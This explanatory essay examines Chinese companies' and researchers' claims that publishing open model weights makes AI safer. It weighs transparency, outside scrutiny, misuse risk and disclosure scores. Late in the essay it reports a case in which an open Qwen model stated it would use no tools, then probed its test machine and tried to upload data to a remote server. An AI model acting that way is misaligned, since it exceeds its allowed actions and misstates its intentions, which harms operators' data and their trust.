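# Chinese industry arguments that open model weights make AI safer

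## Open weights and the four claims that they make AI safer

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor them and cut them off. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and these companies and some researchers close to them argue that doing so makes AI safer. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, makes a similar case from the American side. Critics answer that nobody can take back published weights, and that attackers get the same abilities from them as defenders do.

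*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a draft rule from China's commerce ministry that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time) abroad. Open-source technologies would get that approval automatically. At about the same time, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted federal civilian agencies' use of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, as a supplier.

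### What developers publish and what they keep

During training, a program runs examples through the model and slightly adjusts the weights, which are numbers, each time until the outputs are right more often. Qwen4-35B-A3B, from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba, has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

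Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, without an account and without the developer seeing what they ask. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is a further and much cheaper round of training on examples they choose. Alibaba's licence for Qwen4-35B-A3B allows modification and commercial use, and DeepSeek mostly uses the similarly permissive MIT licence. Alibaba designed this Qwen model for local use, but a model with trillions of parameters needs powerful servers, so many people can use one only through a hosting company.

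Developers usually release the weights without the training data or training code. Many people hold that "open source" should include all three, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open-weight models, calls that level of openness uncommon. Developers may also withhold the software that serves a model efficiently to many users. DeepSeek published some of its serving software for Huawei's chips on 2 December 2026, but a researcher quoted in 崔 (2026), *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, notes that several components of the full online service are still missing.

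Developers usually publish only summaries of their safety test results, if they publish them at all. In a risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek promised to publish a summary of its evaluations and its reasons for release alongside each model. It did not commit to publishing the full safety analysis of its most capable systems, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out.

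Four companies matter most here:

- Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Qwen4-35B-A3B is its newest open one, but it kept the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed in November 2026.
- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, makes the models of the same name, and its V4.1 Flash was among the new open models that Brand and Lambert listed in October.
- Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, makes GLM. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model; the newer GLM-5.4 reached paying subscribers in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).
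- Moonshot makes Kimi, which Tech Policy Press counted in August 2026 among the cheaper rivals to American closed models that customers can host themselves.

### The four claims

Companies usually make several of these arguments together. According to DeepSeek's December policy, as reported by 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect and verify a model's behaviour, keep data under local control, and provide adaptable defences that reduce dependence on any single point of failure. That sentence combines at least three different safety arguments, which rest on different premises, so one can fail even if another holds.

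The transparency claim is the simplest:

1. If people can see how a model works, they can make it safer or decide not to use it.
2. Published weights let people see how a model works.
3. So publishing weights makes AI safer.

Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds. The weights file contains billions of numbers and no explanation of them. Researchers can still study the model in ways a closed service doesn't allow, such as recording what happens inside the network as it answers, or altering a part to find out what changes. This is an advantage, but it gives them only a partial understanding, and they usually don't have the training data that would explain where many behaviours come from. Alibaba relies on Premise 2 when it argues on its policy page that open weights build trust.

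The outside-scrutiny claim asks for less insight and more labour:

1. Developers miss some flaws in their own models and have commercial reasons to play down others.
2. Published weights let independent people test a model however they like, without permission and without the service's filters in the way.
3. Those people report the flaws they find, and somebody corrects them.
4. The corrections reach the copies that people actually use.
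5. So publishing weights makes AI safer.

Premise 2 is solid here. A developer can replace a closed model partway through a study, whereas a second laboratory can download the same open weights as the first and repeat the test exactly. The argument is weaker after that, because competent people may not have tested a model even though they are free to, and the flaws that testers publish may remain uncorrected.

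In the shared flaw-finding claim, the model is a tool for securing other things:

1. Capable models can find vulnerabilities in ordinary software.
2. Attackers will have such models whatever any one developer decides.
3. Published weights give many more defenders a comparable model, which they can run on private code without sending that code to another company.
4. Those defenders prevent more harm by repairing vulnerabilities than attackers cause with the same weights.
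5. So publishing weights makes AI safer.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. An attacker needs only one working vulnerability, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing and install it everywhere. A better model speeds up some of the defender's steps much more than others.

Last comes the dispersed-power claim, which Tang Jie of Zhipu has pressed in a memo:

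1. A small group that controlled access to frontier AI could abuse it, deny it to everyone else, or fail and leave nothing in its place.
2. No company or government can take back weights that other people have already downloaded.
3. Open-weight models are good enough to stand in for the closed frontier.
4. AI is less dangerous overall when more people hold it.
5. So publishing weights makes AI safer.

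Premise 3 depends on what companies choose to release, which can change. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max after publishing those of earlier Qwen flagships. Premise 4 is plausible for censorship or a supplier that cuts off its customers, but much less plausible for weapons, because the danger grows with the number of people who have them.

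The outside-scrutiny and shared flaw-finding claims are easy to confuse, because people use the word "vulnerability" in both. The signatories of Microsoft's letter do so. In one paragraph they discuss cyber defence and say that open models allow many teams to discover and remedy vulnerabilities; in the next, researchers examine the behaviour of the models and identify vulnerabilities there. But a model flaw is a weakness in the model itself, such as a form of words that gets it to help with a poison it should refuse to discuss. A software vulnerability is a weakness in something else, say a web server, which the model may help somebody find. (An exploit is a working attack that uses one.)

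We can therefore learn very little about model flaws from evidence about software vulnerabilities. If a company shows that its model found a hundred serious bugs in widely used programs, that helps make the programs safer, but we still don't know whether anyone has fixed the model's safeguards. If nobody has, the model's skill makes those flaws more dangerous, because it will find bugs for anyone who gets past its refusals as well as for defenders.

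### Many eyes, and where the comparison with software breaks

Both claims draw on the experience of open-source software. In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), Eric Raymond wrote a line that programmers still repeat, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people read the code, any given mistake will be obvious to one of them. The American letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and later argues that open source showed transparency can be more secure than obscurity, so AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models.

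Many reviewers can find and fix flaws in open source software because people write source code for other people to read. A reviewer can point to the line where a program fails to check a password, explain the error and propose a fix. A file of weights has no line that makes the model help with a cyberattack. Reviewers learn what a model does mainly by running it, and testing can reveal flaws but cannot prove that none remain. They also cannot rebuild the model, because developers usually do not release the training data and code.

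Open weights differ most from open-source software in how developers repair flaws. When a software project publishes a correction, users have a reason to install it, because the bug endangers them, though they are often slow to do so. When a developer corrects a flaw in an open model, it trains and publishes a new version, but anyone who kept the old file can go on using it. The people keenest to keep it may be those the safeguard was meant to stop, such as a criminal who has found that the old model will write malware. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once, including criminals.

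So outside scrutiny of open weights can improve the next model and warn people who use the current one honestly. These benefits are worthwhile, but they are much smaller than those that outside scrutiny brings to open-source software.

### The misuse objection

A commercial model has several safeguards. Training teaches it to refuse some requests, filters on the developer's servers screen inputs and outputs, and staff watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Only the trained refusals are included when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek accepts that the guardrails on its servers do not come with a download, and that its control over later uses weakens once the weights are released (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

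An open model's refusals of harmful requests may not last, because fine-tuning can train it to stop refusing as well as adapt it to a law firm's paperwork. DeepSeek's licence and terms of use cover the harms the company is worried about, but such terms mainly deter people who already intend to follow them.

A developer of open weights can also see very little of how its model is misused. A company that runs a closed service can notice that a customer is probing hospital networks, ban the account and warn the hospitals. After a release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research and take complaints, so it will often learn of an attack when everyone else does. A developer cannot undo the release of open weights, even if it underestimated the model. People can keep using the weights, including in ways that become practical only when somebody invents a better tool for running the model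 or a cheaper way to modify it.

The objection holds even if open weights are usually harmless, as long as one release has one dangerous ability that attackers can use faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, gives biology as the likely case. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even when it goes as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Having more testers and defenders would not make up for that difference in speed.

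The most promising answer is probably a safeguard that still works after the weights are downloaded. Alibaba says that it removed data aimed at boosting attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. Using fine-tuning to teach a model a skill it never acquired is harder than using it to switch off a refusal. However, Alibaba did not publish Qwen4-Max's weights. Anthropic also sees promise in its recent work with the research company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

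### The American letter and Anthropic's reply

The July 2026 letter concedes much of the objection. It says that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It responds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can also leak, be misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. It adds that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

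Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US from limiting open models in the name of safety. Microsoft coordinated it, and Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike signed it, among others. OpenAI signed later. Many of these companies sell chips, computing or products that do better when open models are plentiful, and the letter emphasizes access, competition and customer control more than safety. Neither fact makes the safety argument wrong, but the letter contains no test results, incidents or estimates of harm on either side, so it can't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers.

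Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is more modest than the four claims that openness makes AI safer, because it could be true even if openness made no difference to safety.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition.

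Amodei does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that the answer "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, undergo mandatory tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend). The testing would have to be global and include China.

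Laboratory testing is a better way to settle the matter than assertion, but it settles only part of it. A laboratory can measure what a model is able to do, and a careful one will first remove the filters and train away the refusals, since attackers will. Only experience after release can show how many hospitals use the model to repair their systems and how many gangs use it to break in.

### Marginal risk

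The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model explains an attack that is already in textbooks, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks. A release makes AI safer only if it prevents more expected harm than it adds. Each company's argument has to pass that test, whichever of the four claims it starts from.

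Anthropic has used the marginal-risk argument in its own defense. In June 2026, a US export-control order led it to switch off two of its models worldwide. The company called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question. The Next Web remarks that the open letter made essentially the same argument a month later, that a restriction takes a capability away from people who follow the rules while it remains available elsewhere.

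The test applies to both attackers and defenders. If attackers could have used another model anyway, A is small, but defenders could have used that model too, so P is also smaller. To show a benefit, a company has to identify something that open weights gave defenders and the alternatives did not. For example, defenders may have been unable to send their code off-site, or closed services may have refused to help with security work or charged too much.

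The baseline also rises with each release, because the release becomes part of what people can already do. A long run of releases that each add little can therefore greatly increase risk without any single developer looking responsible. 程 lists marginal contribution and cumulative contribution as separate items that DeepSeek will record in each of its risk estimates.

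## Alibaba's case that open weights build trust

In *Why Open Weight?*, a short policy page, Alibaba explains why it publishes the weights of many Qwen models. The page is undated, but a companion page, *Our Approach*, mentions the Qwen3.5 models, so Alibaba probably wrote both in 2026. Most of the reasons concern access. Few small companies can afford to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and a company that downloads one can fine-tune it on sensitive data without sending that data to anyone else. The safety argument is three sentences long and appears under the heading "Openness builds trust".

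### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The public can get a model's parameters (its weights), its documentation and the tools for evaluating it.
2. So researchers, companies and civil society can inspect the model and verify independently how it performs.
3. They find vulnerabilities early.
4. The model therefore becomes safer, more reliable and better aligned with human values.

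The vulnerabilities in step 3 are model flaws, so Alibaba is making the transparency claim and then adding the outside-scrutiny claim to it.

Step 1 is true of the weights but less true of Alibaba's test materials and documentation. In 2025 researchers from Stanford and three other American universities reviewed everything Alibaba had published about Qwen 3, its flagship model that May. According to their *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Alibaba had written a detailed technical report but had not released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun its tests, some of which used in-house benchmarks. Alibaba has since documented at least one large release less thoroughly. When it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it had not yet released a technical report or a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests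 and limits, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from that month.

Step 2 is mostly right, though few teams have the machines to run a model as large as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

Step 3's claim that flaws are found early is doubtful. Alibaba did not disclose whether any outside group had tested Qwen 3 before release. If outsiders first get a model at release, they find its flaws after people have already copied it. When Alibaba launched Qwen 3, it reported more than 300 million downloads of Qwen models and over 100,000 derivative models. If someone reports a flaw two months after release, Alibaba can fix it in the next Qwen model, but the report comes too late for existing copies and derivatives.

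Step 4 needs somebody at Alibaba to receive the reports and act on them. The researchers looked for a reward scheme for people who find flaws, a defined process for reporting them, and a promise not to sue people who test in good faith. They gave Alibaba no points for any of these. Alibaba's *Model Governance*, another policy page, invites users to report suspected violations, but it means other users breaking Alibaba's rules, not flaws in the model.

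### Why the most capable models stay closed

Under "Balancing openness and safety" on the same page, Alibaba writes that its most capable models are available only through its own tools or its API, which lets customers' programs send requests to a model on Alibaba's servers. This allows the company to monitor use in real time, enforce its rules, respond quickly to new threats and keep updating its safeguards "without affecting legitimate users".

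Taken literally, these two passages are in tension. If outside inspection makes models safer, the most capable models need it most, but Alibaba doesn't let outsiders inspect those models.

They can be reconciled if the harm from misuse grows much faster with a model's capability than the benefit of outside inspection. Publishing a model that writes slightly better phishing emails than last year's helps criminals a little, and the benefits of letting thousands of people study and adapt it could easily be larger. If a model can find unknown bugs in hospital software overnight, outsiders would still learn a lot from inspecting it, but criminals could do far more harm with it. A company that believed this would publish models below some level of capability and keep more capable ones on its own servers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has expressed a similar view, calling open-weight models a public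 good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

Critics can reply that Alibaba has then conceded the misuse argument, because it gives up every advantage it lists for its managed service when it publishes weights. On the *Model Governance* page, Alibaba forbids using Qwen for fraud, invasion of privacy and bypassing security safeguards, among other things, and it can limit or suspend the accounts of users who violate these rules. Somebody who runs a downloaded copy has no account to suspend. Many Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the conditions Alibaba lists for it are to keep the copyright notices, mark any changes and include the licence. None of these conditions restricts what people use the model for.

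This objection is right, but it weakens Alibaba's case less than it seems to. Alibaba can accept that the risk of misuse justifies closing some models and still argue that it doesn't justify closing the rest. It can no longer claim, though, that openness improves safety in general. Its argument now depends on where the line between the two groups falls, and it hasn't drawn one. "Most capable" is only a rank within Alibaba's own range, so a model loses it when Alibaba trains a better one, regardless of what the older model can do. A meaningful safety line would specify an ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and a test for it. The Stanford researchers gave Alibaba no point for risk thresholds on Qwen 3 because it had not disclosed any.

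The policy also leaves out a third possibility, which is to let selected outsiders examine a closed model before its release, under whatever conditions the developer needs. That would bring some of the benefits of inspection to the models where flaws matter most. (Zhipu tried yet another arrangement with GLM-5.3, whose weights it delayed.)

Alibaba also says it keeps control of its most advanced models because this enables it to give away many others. Presumably it means that sales of the closed models help pay for the open ones. This is a good business reason, but a cloud company with no safety worries would have the same one.

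### What Alibaba released in 2026

Alibaba's practice has changed twice since the summer. From January 2025, when it started its top "Max" line, it offered those models only through its own service and published weights for smaller ones. Qwen3.7-Max, from earlier in 2026, was still closed. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* on 13 August that Alibaba had released the model's weights that day, a first for a Max model.

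So for a while the sentence about the most capable models was out of date, or nearly so. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and lacks the full million-token context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once), while customers of Alibaba's own service get the long context and can also give the model images and video. Alibaba's custom licence for the weights also requires a separate agreement with companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or building coding assistants on it. These limits protect Alibaba's sales more obviously than they prevent misuse.

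Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max on 16 November without mentioning a release of the model's weights, and promised only that smaller Qwen4 models would be open, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). In early December 2026, Alibaba was therefore again withholding its strongest model, as its policy page describes.

A fixed capability threshold can't explain this record. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks into a single score. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.7-Max, which it kept closed, scored 47. Within months, in August, Alibaba published the weights of two models that scored higher. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, and Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a consumer's computer, scored 52. The score measures usefulness rather than danger, so Qwen3.7-Max may have been worse in some way that mattered for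 safety, but that seems unlikely for an older model in the same family.

A threshold that moves with the competition is a better explanation. Moonshot had recently released Kimi K3, which scored 60, so anyone who wanted an open model of that strength already had one, and releasing Qwen3.8-Max probably added little risk. But commercial rivalry would also explain the decision. Moonshot and Zhipu had been trading the lead among open models while Alibaba kept its best models to itself, and Alibaba had an obvious reason to want the lead back. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations from the August release. Alibaba could make that possible by publishing the risk assessment behind each decision.

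### How transparent is Alibaba?

The transparency claim has a weakness that we can check. If publishing weights makes a developer's work visible, as claimed, developers that publish them should be more transparent than those that don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of a yearly study, measured the transparency of 13 companies. The same project produced the findings on Qwen 3.

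The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles incidents. A company gets the point if it has disclosed enough, whether or not the disclosure is flattering.

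Seven of the companies wrote their own reports. Alibaba and five others did not, so the researchers searched Alibaba's public documents with the help of a Chinese speaker and an AI agent that looked for anything they had missed. Two people, working separately, scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company could then contest its result.

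Alibaba scored 26, against an average of 41. The table gives all 13 companies' totals and each company's points on the ten indicators about risks and the measures it took in training to reduce them.

| Company | Flagship's weights | Total (of 100) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 7 |
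| Google | Closed | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 |

The open developers' lead, which seems to support Alibaba, depends on three companies. The five open developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35. Without IBM and AI21 Labs on the open side and Writer on the closed side, both groups average about 30. One of the 100 points is for publishing weights, which slightly favors open developers. With so few companies, all of these averages are weak evidence. Still, publishing weights plainly does not commit a company to publishing much else, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cautions against assuming that it does.

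The last column, which covers risks and mitigations, matters more for safety, and Alibaba got no points there. It had not listed the risks it considered for Qwen 3, published results of risk tests or described what it had done in training to reduce those risks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their flagship models closed, got seven points each. DeepSeek did only slightly better than Alibaba, and the two companies got the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators.

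A defender of Alibaba could say that open weights make these disclosures less necessary, because anyone who doubts that Qwen 3 is safe can test it. This argument has some merit, since a reader of Anthropic's results has to trust Anthropic more than a Qwen user has to trust Alibaba. But a hospital choosing a model will rarely have the staff to test whether it helps people make nerve agents, and would do better with a developer's published results that outsiders could check. A developer can publish both its weights and such results, as IBM did.

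The Index is a limited test of safety. It scores disclosure, so a zero means that Alibaba published too little about its risk testing, though it may have done a good deal in private. Companies that took part could also correct omissions, and scores rose by almost ten points on average while the researchers discussed them with the companies. Some of Alibaba's low score may therefore come from not taking part, though Anthropic did not submit a report either. The researchers, all based in the United States, add that Chinese companies may answer to their government through channels that the indicators miss. Qwen 3 is also an old model by now. Stan reports that Alibaba did describe some safety measures for Qwen4-Max, including training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that model is closed, which makes it a slightly awkward example for the transparency claim.

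### The training data

Alibaba made a bolder claim in February 2025, before it wrote the policy page. *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Journey*, an article on its news site Alizila, lists "Transparency and Trust" among the aims of the company's open-source work and says that open source lets researchers and developers "inspect code and training data".

Outsiders couldn't examine the training data or training code for Qwen 3, which came out a few months later. Alibaba got no points for giving any outside party access to the data, describing the data well enough for someone to reassemble it, or releasing the code. Of the 13 companies, only IBM earned the points for access and reassembly. Alibaba's sentence is a fair description of open source in the full sense, but it was wrong about Qwen.

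The most basic question in this part of the Index is how a company acquired its data, and Alibaba scored zero on it. To get the point, a company has to say which of a handful of methods it used, such as crawling the web, buying licences, using its customers' data or generating text with other models. The researchers' sample answer is two sentences long. Alibaba's technical report says that the data came to 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 119 languages and dialects, and that an earlier Qwen model extracted text from a large number of PDF-like documents. But it doesn't make clear where the documents came from, or whether Alibaba crawled the web for the rest. Across all 12 indicators on acquiring data, Alibaba earned two points, both for explaining which of its models had produced synthetic training text and what the text was for. DeepSeek also earned two, OpenAI one and Anthropic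 three, so disclosing little about data acquisition is common across the industry, including among open developers.

Training data matters for safety because many questions about a model are about what it was trained on, such as whether it learned from papers on making viruses more transmissible, or had already seen the questions in a benchmark on which it scored well. Alibaba measured and disclosed the overlap between training data and benchmarks for Qwen2, but not for Qwen 3.

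On the newer policy page, Alibaba no longer mentions training data. It describes public access to "model parameters, documentation, and evaluation tools", a narrower claim that more accurately reflects what it publishes.

### What researchers can learn from the weights

Someone who downloads an open model can find out exactly how it is built. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest Qwen 3 model, with a configuration file detailed enough for an outsider to implement the whole design. The model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, because part of the network is divided into 128 blocks, called "experts", and each token goes to only eight of them. A researcher can therefore record which experts a dangerous request activates, switch some of them off and see whether the answer changes. Google and OpenAI got no points for this kind of information about their flagship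 models, and their users can't run such experiments.

Researchers can't tell from the weights why a model came to behave as it does. An incident in October 2026 shows how much this can matter. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, was testing the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a security analyst's task, writing a rule to catch malware downloads. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) relays Cohere's account that the model stated in its written reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

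Researchers soon proposed that the model could have learned this behaviour in training, an explanation that Сизов (2026) sets out in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. Developers train models to act as agents by rewarding them for completing tasks in thousands of simulated work environments. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. This seems to me much likelier than espionage, which some people suspected, because the behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model sent a placeholder when it did.

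But this remains a guess. Cohere had the weights and could run the model as often as it wanted. It even supplied the beginning of a network command to see how the model would finish it, though critics objected that this steered the model towards the upload instead of measuring how often it happens unprompted. Even with this access, Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The answer lies in the training environments, which Alibaba has not published.

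The episode partly supports Alibaba's argument. An outside company found a rare and worrying behaviour in an open model and made it public, as step 3 predicts. But it also counts against another of Alibaba's selling points, that running a model yourself keeps your data in-house. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that an untrusted model can leak data even from a customer's own machines.

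It is less clear whether anyone repaired the flaw. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the news broke, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Stan describes the safety measures in Qwen4-Max as following scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, but Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, only 16 days after Cohere's announcement. That left very little time to change how a model of 2.4 trillion parameters learns, so Alibaba had probably settled on most of those measures before the announcement. Even if it has since fixed the flaw in newer models, old copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may still very occasionally try to send a file to Beijing.

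## Chinese researchers and developers on whether openness improves safety

Alibaba makes the argument that openness improves AI safety in three sentences on its policy page. Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues, academics who work with the company, later argued in *Open-Source AI* (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, July 2025) that cooperation is the core value of open-source AI and that Chinese developers also cooperate to make it safer. They then surveyed more than a thousand users of open models, who doubted safety more than any other benefit.

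At least two of the eight people who drafted the report came from AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute. Two Shanghai government departments, one of them the city's internet regulator, were the report's guiding bodies. None of them had an obvious reason to emphasize doubts about openness.

### The theory of cooperation

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which performed well on limited resources, convinced Jia and colleagues that AI can progress without a contest of scale. In the common view of AI as such a contest, companies pile up data and computing power, keep what they learn secret and push up the cost of entry until only a few of them are left. Jia and colleagues add that there is no single race to win, because progress depends on several things at once, such as libraries of formal mathematics, model designs and hardware. They also argue that AI does society little good until people in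 ordinary industries adapt it to their work, which can't happen inside one company's laboratory.

They define cooperation in three parts. The parties recognise that they depend on one another, look for shared interests, and each decide what to do by asking how they would want the others to behave. They call the last part a move from a Nash equilibrium to a Kantian one. In a Nash equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the others are doing. If two laboratories each gain by hiding their results, whatever the other does, both will hide them, even though both would be better off if both shared. In a Kantian equilibrium, each follows the policy it would want everyone to follow, so both share.

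The pioneers of open-source software cared most about the freedom to use, study, change and share a program, and cooperation was a by-product. Jia and colleagues think cooperation has to be the main aim in AI, because hardly anyone has the computing power and skill to exercise those freedoms on a large model alone. A year later, China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) likewise described inclusiveness and cooperation as the core value of open-weight models.

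This account doesn't show that openness improves safety, though it may explain well why openness speeds up innovation. Two laboratories that share results are both trying to build something useful, but a developer that publishes weights can't stop criminals from downloading them, and criminals don't ask which policy everyone should follow. Kantian reasoning can also count against publishing. A developer whose model could help a novice make a pathogen would have to ask whether it wants every developer to publish such a model, and presumably it doesn't.

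### Which safety mechanisms need open weights

Jia and colleagues make the safety argument in one sentence. They write that Chinese open-source developers have created ethics initiatives, community rules, reviews of whether models' content complies with regulations, codes of conduct and third-party safety testing. They argue that these measures pool developers' knowledge, let many parties control risks and improve quality together, and make the whole ecosystem more resilient. They don't give an example of a flaw that anyone found or corrected this way.

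A closed developer could readily adopt most of these measures, such as signing an ethics pledge and writing rules for its users. It is also better placed than an open developer to enforce those rules.

Content review is a slightly different case, because part of it deals with a problem that openness creates. ModelScope, a Chinese site where developers share open models, offered more than 70,000 of them in mid-2025, and somebody has to check what people upload. A closed developer can review its own model too, but it doesn't have to worry about versions that strangers have modified.

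Open weights make a real difference to third-party testing because nobody needs permission to test them. A closed developer can give trusted testers generous access, and can even switch off its filters for them, but it can also refuse. This is the same as the outside-scrutiny claim, to which the other four mechanisms add little.

Elsewhere Jia and colleagues concede that models are too complex and hard to interpret for people to build them together as they do software, so they think the community's first task is to help people run the models. That is sensible, but it weakens the idea that an open community pools a special kind of knowledge, because people who only run a model learn about its flaws from its answers, as users of a closed service do.

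Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, make the comparison with software more confidently. They argue that communities can quickly find and repair an open model's flaws because its code, parameters and training process are transparent, and that independent bodies can audit it. But the training process usually isn't transparent, and they class models such as Llama 3 as only partly open because the data stays closed. They also mention, without giving a reference, a Linux Foundation report that found much faster repairs in open models than in closed systems. Even if that is right, a repair doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

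Zheng and Li give safety arguments for both open and closed models, without claiming that openness is safer overall. They warn that attackers can study open code and that malicious users can exploit public parameters, and they credit closed developers with strict version control and security testing. But they also note that researchers couldn't properly assess GPT-4's biases and weaknesses because OpenAI kept its design and training data secret.

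Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, raises a more practical problem. Someone who runs a model locally also needs software to serve it and usually a separate program to chat with it. Wu argues that the chat program's makers can publish its code to show that the program is safe, but that this doesn't prove users' private data are safe, because every conversation passes through it. Wu also reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models, had introduced a vulnerability that attackers could exploit. These vulnerabilities are in the software rather than the models, but people who run their own models become responsible for fixing them.

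### What users of open models told the researchers

Jia and colleagues ran their survey with ModelScope from 14 to 19 July 2025. They advertised it on the site's home page and in a group for its developers, and received 1,136 valid responses. As far as they knew, theirs was the first survey of participants in Chinese open-source AI.

Respondents rated how much open source contributes to each of six benefits. The table gives the percentages from the survey's chart; the remaining respondents answered "almost none" or "not sure".

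| Proposed benefit | Little | Sometimes | Greatly | Sometimes or greatly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting varied needs | 15 | 34 | 42 | 76 |
| Wider use of AI products | 15 | 36 | 39 | 75 |
| More efficient innovation | 15 | 32 | 42 | 74 |
| Less time from research to product | 14 | 34 | 40 | 74 |
| Lower costs | 16 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Better safety | 23 | 34 | 29 | 63 |

In their text, the researchers report 61% support for the safety benefit, with 28% answering "greatly", and more than 70% support for each of the other benefits. They don't explain why the text and chart differ by a point or two, but safety ranks last in both.

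The 61% includes everyone who answered "sometimes". Fewer than three in ten thought that open source improves safety greatly. Support was lower for safety than for the other benefits mostly because more people answered "little", 23% compared with about 15%. Jia and colleagues accept that the community has reservations about whether open source improves safety.

Respondents' most common reasons for choosing open models were lower cost (56%) and easier deployment (47%). The most common reason for choosing closed models was stronger safety control (43%), but the chart shows that 32% gave the same reason for choosing open models, where it ranked third. Both groups could be right about their own situation, because some customers most want to keep their data in-house and others want a supplier that watches for attacks.

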